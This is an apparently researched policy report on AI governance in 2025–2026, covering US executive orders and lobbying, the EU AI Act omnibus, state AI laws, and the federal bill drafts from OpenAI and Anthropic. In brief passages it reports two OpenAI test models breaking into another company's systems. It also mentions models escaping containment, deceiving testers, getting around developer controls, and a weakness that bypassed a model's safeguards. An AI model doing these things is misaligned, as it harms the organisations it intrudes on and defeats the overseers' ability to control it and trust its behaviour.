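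Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing, and that Sacks secured a voluntary system when others wanted a mandatory one. The clause was already in the May draft, so if Sacks won it, he did so before the publicized phone call. After the signing, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quoted him praising the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. Less than two weeks earlier, he had helped stop a draft that contained the same prohibition.

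Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked Hassett's idea, saying that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", so it would be unfair to credit the exclusion to Sacks alone. The account of Sacks's part rests on a single unnamed source. But it fits the research on older rules better than the story of the phone call does, because it suggests that the most important choice came during drafting and left no public record of who had asked for it.

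### Vetting one model at a time

The signed order didn't settle how the government would deal with powerful models. Before it, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites, but hadn't applied the same scrutiny to a comparable OpenAI model. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it.

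The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. That may be formally true, but OpenAI had just watched the government pull a rival's models off the market and couldn't easily refuse a request. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as company-by-company interventions with few published standards. Sacks had warned that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing, and something close to that happened, though through export controls rather than the process he had objected to.

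In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without the order, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. They thought a settled process would prevent this. Trump signed the order a week later, but officials kept improvising, so the lack of an order can't have been the whole problem.

The dispute with Anthropic also reopened the question of whether AI companies should have to report weaknesses in their models' safeguards to the government. Biden's order had required this until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export controls followed a warning from Amazon about such a weakness, a way around a model's safeguards. A source told Axios that the controls might have been unnecessary if there had been an agreed way to judge how serious these weaknesses are. The reporting requirement wouldn't have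 created such a standard by itself, but it would have given officials more test results to base one on.

When the government vets AI models case by case, outsiders have very little to reopen. A union or campaign group can't comment on a framework it hasn't read, and a private negotiation over a release date has no docket. Developers take part in these negotiations but don't always do well in them, as Anthropic found.

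A developer had more control over the voluntary accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September. Zuckerberg drafted it, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said he had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Other executives had been calling for a slowdown, but Zuckerberg, who wrote the industry's joint response, had played down the danger. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign.

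### Did the industry set this agenda?

The four tests produce different results for 2025 and 2026. In 2025, the first request on record was Trump's own campaign promise. The White House reopened rules that might slow AI down but did not address gaps in protection, which suited developers who wanted lighter regulation. But Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order without any lobbying. The review, the request for information and the order on state laws all followed from the same policy.

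Plenty of evidence from 2026 supports this rival explanation too. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised never to stifle the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Axios found that he was personally "not keen" on the May order, and a source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said he "just hates regulation".

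A desire for deregulation doesn't fully explain the administration's choices, because it also spent weeks drafting a vetting order and restricted Anthropic's models. The May draft also records what officials planned before the last round of pressure, which is evidence most studies of lobbying lack. Compared with that plan, the objections won the industry a twelve-day delay and cut the government's maximum access by 60 days. The true effect of lobbying was probably larger, because the industry had already contributed to the draft. Developers didn't all want the same thing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for voluntary vetting.

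Sacks's role makes the two explanations hard to separate. Until March 2026 he held a post that Trump's orders assigned to help review Biden's measures and advise on which state laws to challenge. He was a venture capitalist with close ties to the industry, but also an official carrying out the president's policy. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence beyond his career that the industry acted through him. By May he had left the post and was passing on companies' complaints by telephone, which is much closer to lobbying.

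## Who reopened the EU's AI Act before it fully applied?

Each of the American orders needed only one signature, but changing the EU's AI Act requires the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, to agree to a proposal from the European Commission. The EU completed that process in about eight months, before most of the Act's duties had taken effect.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and detailed documentation, on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education, credit assessment or policing, or because it is part of a product that the EU already regulates for safety, such as a medical device, lift or toy. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The bans took effect in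 February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and in August 2027 for those in regulated products.

### The review that the Act had planned

Under the Act's review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to extend the high-risk list to new areas, change the list of systems with extra transparency duties, and make supervision more effective. A full evaluation is due in 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Unlike most of the American reviews, the 2028 review leans towards more protection, because the legislators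 who wrote the Act chose its questions in advance.

The first annual assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. Officials asked national governments for their views, held a consultation that drew 547 responses, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that relies mostly on news reports. Companies sent 150 of the responses, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. Most respondents didn't ask the Commission to remove any ban or take any use off the high-risk list. Just over 10% proposed further bans, and about 20% wanted a longer or broader high-risk list. These shares may understate demand for additions, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

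The assessment identified one potential gap in the bans: AI systems that generate child abuse imagery or sexual images of real people without their consent. Other concerns, including companion chatbots, tenant screening, debt collection and emotion recognition in migration, went onto a list for monitoring. The Commission's main reason for waiting was lack of experience, since the bans were new, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk duties hadn't started. Most of the governments that replied also thought it was too early to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

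That was a sensible reason to wait, but by then the Commission had been trying for six months to amend other parts of the same untested law.

### The route through the omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed two "omnibus" bills on digital rules, each amending several laws at once. One was on AI and the other mainly on data protection.

The pressure to reopen the AI Act began as a general demand for fewer rules. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed the accumulation of rules for part of Europe's difficulties. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a programme to simplify EU rules. National leaders called for more simplification in March, June and October, and specifically mentioned digital rules in October. The passages the Commission quotes from their statements don't mention the AI Act's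 deadlines.

EAIF (2025), which speaks for European AI start-ups and small companies, did raise the issue of the deadlines that October, warning that "harmonised standards" for the high-risk duties were unlikely to be fully available in time. These are technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies with the law. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate human oversight mean, without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

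The text of the proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), describes the consultations behind it:

- three public consultations in spring 2025, on AI strategy, cybersecurity and data, which included questions on simplification and drew 718 responses
- a call for evidence on the whole digital package, open from 16 September to 14 October, which drew 513
- a panel of small businesses, which drew 106
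- a "reality check", in which selected organisations described their experience of the rules
- "a large number" of bilateral meetings, without a count

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, five weeks after the call for evidence closed. The Commission reported broad support for applying some digital rules more simply. Its staff also wrote that people often wanted clarity about the existing rules more than different ones. Guidance could have provided that clarity without reopening the law, and the Commission also promised a long list of guidelines.

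Major proposals normally come with an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of several options. For this one, the Commission published only a staff paper, in which it argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no options worth comparing. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected that reasoning. It said the omnibus procedure was meant for minor technical amendments, but the Commission was using it for far-reaching ones. Its complaint covers both bills but fits the data-protection one better.

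Still, AK Europa is right that the AI bill involved real choices. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments in December 2025, addressed why the Commission had proposed a flexible timetable instead of simply moving the dates. The two options had different effects, and Parliament and the Council later chose to move the dates.

The missing standards were a good reason to delay the high-risk duties, and that problem was clear without any experience of applying them. But the missing standards don't explain why the Commission also wanted to abolish a registration duty that hadn't started. If it was too early to know whether the high-risk list was too short, it was also too early to know whether registration was too burdensome.

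### What changed

According to the Council of the EU, Parliament adopted a compromise text and no other amendments on 16 June 2026. The Council approved the text on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the new law took effect, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

The final text is the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The table compares its main provisions with those of the original Act and the proposal.

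| Provision | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Start after standards or other support are ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | Start 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Start date also depends on standards | Start 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
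| Registration of systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | Four months' grace |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | No change | Under machinery law, with matching requirements by August 2028 |
| AI-made intimate images without consent | No explicit ban | No change | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
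| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No change | No change |

Parliament and the Council restored part of what the Commission had wanted to remove. Providers must still register systems that work in a high-risk area but that they consider harmless, perhaps because the systems only do a narrow preparatory task. Without a register, outsiders would find it hard to learn which companies had exempted themselves.

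AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* explains the switch to fixed dates as a way to end uncertainty about when the rules take effect. The switch also removed an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's version, the high-risk duties could have started early if the standards were ready early, so anyone able to slow down the standards could have postponed the duties until the final deadline.

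The postponement will have effects after the new dates pass, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it may never have to. Makers update most software often, so the value of the exemption will depend on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

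The new law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance, for example, doesn't count. The Commission had said its own amendments wouldn't affect which systems the Act regulates, but the law that came out of the negotiations does.

### What stayed

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* points out that the list of high-risk uses is unchanged. Machinery is no longer in the high-risk regime, but medical devices, toys and lifts are. The existing bans also remain, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause.

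The duties on general-purpose models were already in force, as CMS notes, and they did not change. These duties fall most directly on the models' developers. The postponement mainly benefits the many companies that make or use high-risk systems, such as sellers of recruitment software, banks and hospital suppliers. Developers also gain when they sell high-risk systems themselves, or when their customers are less worried about buying. But if a developer had dictated the agenda, it would probably have started with the rules about its own models.

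Supervision of developers became more centralised. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. National authorities keep some areas, including policing, border control and finance. Developers may prefer one supervisor to 27 national ones, but the AI Office also gets powers to inspect and fine them. Whether they benefit will depend largely on its staff. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could find internally.

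### Who asked for which change

Almost every side supported the postponement, including the start-ups. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that compliance wasn't realistic without standards, guidance and working authorities. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also wanted the high-risk deadlines to follow the standards. Its *Digital Omnibus* adds that unions and employers should help develop those standards where necessary. DIGITALEUROPE's paper came out three months after the proposal, so it is evidence of support for the delay, not of who thought of it.

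Public bodies needed the delay too. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, notes that national governments were late in appointing the authorities to enforce the Act. The European standards bodies were late with the standards, and in May 2026 the Commission was still working on its guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. A company could fairly complain that it had to meet a deadline that every public institution involved had missed, and those institutions had their own reasons to accept the complaint.

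The smaller changes are harder to trace. The official reason for softening the duty on staff knowledge is that "stakeholders" had found it unsuitable for some companies and that it burdened small ones most. The law also extends several small-business privileges to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized business. The Commission had already defined this category in May 2025 for its simplification programme. Small businesses are an unlikely source of the extension, since it gives their larger competitors the same relief.

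The machinery change wasn't in the Commission's proposal, so Parliament or the Council must have added it. It mainly helps companies that build industrial machines, so European manufacturers seem more likely than American developers to have asked for it. But Noll warned about inferring who asked for a change from who gained by it. *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing group to press for faster cuts in EU rules. Parliament had already voted by then, so the group can't have caused the machinery change, though its members may have lobbied separately before.

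The ban on intimate images also came from Parliament and the Council, and it met some resistance because of the deadline. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 governments, including Finland's warning that new bans could complicate and delay the law. Finland's concern was reasonable, since the high-risk duties would have started without standards if the talks had run past August. But the Commission had created much of that time pressure by proposing the bill only nine months before the deadline. A rushed timetable favours whatever is already in the proposal, which in this case was mostly relief for business.

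### The data-protection bill has a different history

Much of the evidence that American technology companies shaped the Digital Omnibus concerns the other bill. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of the technology industry, which spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU by the two campaign groups' count. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of eight major changes closely match industry positions.

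Some of these matches are strong. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, another trade association, both asked the EU to confirm that companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", rather than people's consent, to train AI on personal data. The Commission proposed a new article to that effect. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the definition of personal data to exclude data that a recipient can't link to a person, and the proposal went in that direction too.

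Other proposals match companies' requests less closely. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to support a change that would let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed allowing refusal when a person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would limit the right of access, but a company would have to prove disproportionate effort under Google's and abuse under the Commission's. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves think insurers' lobbying was decisive on automated decisions, even though technology companies would also benefit.

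*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes how the Council handled the bill. Early in 2026, a group of governments under the Cypriot presidency tried to undo some of the Commission's proposals. In March, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries emailed a Danish official, saying he had heard about this and asking to talk. In October, under the Irish presidency and with German support, the Council agreed on a position that restored many of the proposals. The email shows that Meta had good information and easy access to an official, but not that it changed Denmark's view or the Council's.

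Developers had more to gain from this bill, because it dealt with the data they use to train models. By late October it had only reached a Council position, while the AI bill was already law. The two bills shared a call for evidence, and meetings about one may well have covered the other. But a data-protection clause that matches what Google wanted is not evidence of who asked for the new high-risk dates.

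### Meeting records from an earlier omnibus

The best detailed evidence on who gets access to the Commission concerns sustainability rules rather than AI. Omnibus I, the first omnibus of the simplification programme, cut back two laws that require large companies to report on sustainability and check their supply chains for harm. The Commission presented it in February 2025, and it became law a year later. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined the lobbying behind it in *By invitation only*, a study for Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group.

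They used a database of the lobby meetings that the Commission and members of Parliament publish, matched with the EU's register of lobbyists. For the Commission, they counted meetings between 1 December 2024 and 1 October 2026. They also made a formal request for the list of participants in a closed roundtable, held on 6 February 2025 in place of a public consultation, and obtained it 17 months after the event.

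Of the 110 organisations on the list, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Apart from the EU-wide associations, they came from only 12 of the 27 member states. Twelve of the organisations weren't on the lobbying register. The participants made up about 0.5% of registered organisations but had more than a tenth of the lobby meetings the Commission had published since December 2024. Small businesses, whose burdens were a main justification for the bill, had less than 4% of the combined meetings held by the responsible commissioner, his staff and Parliament's lead negotiator. ExxonMobil met the commissioner the day before the roundtable and later claimed that one of the laws had been "modified because of our advocacy".

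ExxonMobil's claim is unusually direct, although a company can exaggerate its own success. The meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access and weaker evidence of influence. Large associations would have had many meetings even without an invitation to a roundtable. The counts probably also miss some of the most useful contacts, because officials don't have to publish meetings they request themselves to get facts or expertise. At the EPA, industry's advantage was greatest in such contacts.

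In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of Omnibus I. The Ombudsman's criticisms included the opaque selection of participants and the small share of non-governmental organisations. The Commission then began to revise its consultation rules. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the revision would let a single commissioner exempt a proposal from consultation and would set no requirements for balance, transparency or registration when officials consult selected groups. If so, the new rules would permit some of what the Ombudsman criticised. *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026) reports that the Commission disputes the study.

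The AI omnibus began more openly, since anyone could answer its call for evidence. But it also lacked an impact assessment and used a reality check, a format the Commission had introduced with Omnibus I. The Ombudsman's finding came in the same month as the proposal, too late to affect how the Commission prepared it. Nobody seems to have published a similar count of meetings for the AI bill. The same database could probably supply one, which would help establish whether developers or manufacturers had more access.

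### Late standards or lobbying?

Many companies don't feel they won. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. They called the simplification programme too slow, too costly and too complicated. A BusinessEurope official said it was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints cover every sector, not just AI, but DIGITALEUROPE's paper makes a similar complaint about the AI bill, saying it misses the core issue.

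In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) agrees that the changes are slight, calling them "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that nearly all the high-risk requirements remain in the text, but "cosmetic" seems too strong for a change that may permanently exempt systems launched before December 2027. Disappointment is also a poor measure of a lobby's influence, because a lobby that asks for a great deal can get half of it and still be disappointed.

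It isn't clear who first asked for the change. National leaders and the Commission publicly demanded simplification after businesses had pressed for less red tape. EAIF's paper came too late to have prompted this. The Commission reopened the provisions that companies found costly and left the list of high-risk uses to the annual review, which found it too early to add anything. The result suits businesses that make or use high-risk systems, especially machine builders. Developers got a short grace period for marking AI-generated content but still have all their duties on general-purpose models. People worried about AI got one new ban and kept the register.

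The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even without lobbying, because the standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. That lack of readiness can't explain the narrower definition of a safety component, the special treatment of machinery or the attempt to abolish registration. If business pressure made a difference, it was most likely in these changes, which were added to the bill because it was already open.

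The delay also weakens the Act's planned review, because the omnibus didn't move the 2028 report on whether to add new high-risk areas. Under the original timetable, the duties on high-risk uses would have applied for two years by then. Now they will have applied for eight months, and the duties on products will start on the day the report is due. The Commission wrote in May 2026 that it couldn't properly evaluate the bans until they had applied for at least a year. If it holds the high-risk duties to the same standard, the 2028 report will also come too early to judge which areas are missing.

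## Do AI developers always ask for weaker rules?

While the EU was amending its AI Act, Colorado and New York eased their own AI laws before the laws took effect, and California dropped parts of its bill before passing it. Technology companies had lobbied for lighter rules in all three states. But in 2026, two of the largest developers asked for stricter rules, OpenAI in California and Anthropic in Congress.

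### Two laws eased before they applied

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The governor, Jared Polis, signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to overturn the Act in April 2026. On 14 May, the state replaced it with a new law that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

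Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will still have to tell customers when AI affects a decision about them, show them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. But "refines" is generous, because the old law made companies responsible for preventing their systems from turning down some groups more often than others. Under the amended law, a rejected applicant will be able to correct a wrong salary figure, but can't tell from one file whether the system is doing this. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but someone has to notice the pattern before they can use that law to challenge it.

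It's hard to say whose request got the law changed. xAI sued only weeks before the repeal, and the federal order of December 2025 had singled out the ban on algorithmic discrimination. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and banks and employers that use AI had at least as much to gain as developers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes. She signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to amend it in the next session. The agreed version borrowed heavily from California's law, SB 53. It dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But it kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much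 shorter deadline than California's, and created a state office to oversee developers.

Hochul and the sponsors settled these changes between the vote and the signature. Unions and campaign groups could lobby them but had no published proposal to comment on. In the older fields, business seemed to have the most influence at stages like this. The public record doesn't show how much of New York's rewrite came from the industry and how much from Hochul's own doubts about the bill.

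### What California gave up

SB 53 was California's second attempt at an AI safety law, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that the bill mainly requires the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An earlier version would also have made them hire independent auditors from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions.

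Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the first large developer to do so. It said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how the bill got weaker (translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026). He said Anthropic had drafted something stronger, which became one of the inputs to the bill, but the legislators behind the bill then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

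Amodei didn't name the company or say which provisions the bill's authors gave up for its neutrality. He was also defending Anthropic against the charge that it had backed a weak law, so he had a reason to blame somebody else. But his account fits Winshell's, and it suggests that the bill's authors valued a single developer's neutrality highly. The concession may also have had a wider effect, because New York then used SB 53 as its model.

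Amodei, by contrast, says that passing SB 53 made it possible for Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also says the company played a key part in the Illinois law, which he calls the strongest in the country. A weak first law can limit how strict the rules become in one state and still be a starting point for stricter rules in another.

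### A yearly chance to change who the law covers

SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

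The department must consider definitions in federal law and international standards, and whether a company could tell in advance that the law applies to it. It must also take input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Other groups, such as unions, can give input too, but officials will presumably start with the groups the law names.

Suppose the department wants to know whether 10²⁶ operations is still the right threshold. If developers have learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, the threshold is too high. Academics can estimate this from published models, but only developers know how much computing their unreleased models used and how those models performed on dangerous tasks. A developer with such figures has an opportunity every year to argue for a higher threshold, or for a lower one that would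 also cover its competitors. The legislature doesn't have to follow the department's advice, but a written recommendation gives it a starting point.

The review doesn't cover what the companies have to do. The department doesn't have to consider whether 15 days is too long a deadline for reporting an incident, whether the definition of an incident is too narrow, or whether the state should bring back audits. Anyone who wants to reopen those questions has to raise them outside the review.

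### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. A month before the request, two models OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

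The company wanted the law to apply to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that the model can't get around the developer's controls.

These changes would close a real gap but few others, because OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition might not cover a model that broke into a hospital's computers and disabled them without exposing any records, or one that deceived its own testers.

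OpenAI was also rewriting its internal safety rules because of the break-in, so it may have been asking for duties that it was about to take on anyway. It made the request ten days before the legislature's last day for passing bills that year, so any amendment would probably have to wait until 2027. These facts don't make the request insincere, but they suggest that OpenAI risked fairly little by making it.

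### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would both regulate AI developers and pre-empt state laws. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits of the leading developers twice a year, that unions and consumer advocates objected to it, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft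 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the draft followed a policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

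Some of Anthropic's draft bill would have made federal law stricter. Independent evaluators would periodically check developers' models and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) is mostly critical of the draft but thinks it improved on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

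Other parts of the draft were looser than the FRONTIER Act or existing state law. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. As Hashim describes it, the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

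The draft would also have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it spared state laws on child safety and civil rights. The displaced laws would have included SB 53, along with any improvements OpenAI had won to it, New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois law that Anthropic says it helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state laws in a similar way, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

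Hashim's complaint about the draft's rigidity got less attention than the threshold for blocking a model, but it matters more for later revisions. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so a campaign group that found the audits worthless would have gained nothing by petitioning it. States couldn't have filled the gap, and California's yearly review would have lost its purpose along with the rest of SB 53. Because only Congress could have tightened the rules, a developer content with the first version would have had little to do to keep it.

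### What Anthropic says it wants now

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. On 30 November, Amodei published a new outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control of the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. The table compares the principles with the October draft. Its last row also draws on Amodei's December defence.

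| | October draft | Amodei's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license |
| What the government could stop | A model's release or use | Releases, and also training and use inside the company |
| Grounds for stopping it | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
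| How it would decide | The Commerce Department petitions a court | A well-defined administrative process |
| State laws on the most capable models | Largely displaced | Federal law mainly a minimum that states could exceed |

The later position is stricter in every row, but it is only an outline. For instance, the exact wording of the pre-emption clause determines whether a state can exceed a federal minimum, and that was the part Anthropic got wrong in October.

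Amodei wrote the December defence in reply to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support what it said it supported. He said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legislative language, and that the draft was a quick attempt to do so. He conceded that the company shouldn't have made it look like a complete bill and that the pre-emption was too broad. He added that he hadn't read it himself because it wasn't a serious effort to pass a law.

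This may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Whatever Amodei had intended, lawmakers received the text, and a busy congressional office could still use it as a starting point even if he hadn't read it.

On the courts, Amodei argued that a power to block models at will only sounds stricter. He thinks agencies with that power often become lax because nobody holds them to careful work, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court or someone else tend to be more rigorous. That is a reasonable argument for making officials give reasons, but US agencies generally have to do so already, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision afterwards. The draft went much further by requiring officials to win in court before they could act. Amodei's argument supports his "well-defined administrative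 process" better than it supports the draft.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November outline obvious "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that the proposals impose fixed costs that big developers can absorb but that don't work for the many small, custom models businesses use. This is the kind of capture that raises barriers to competitors.

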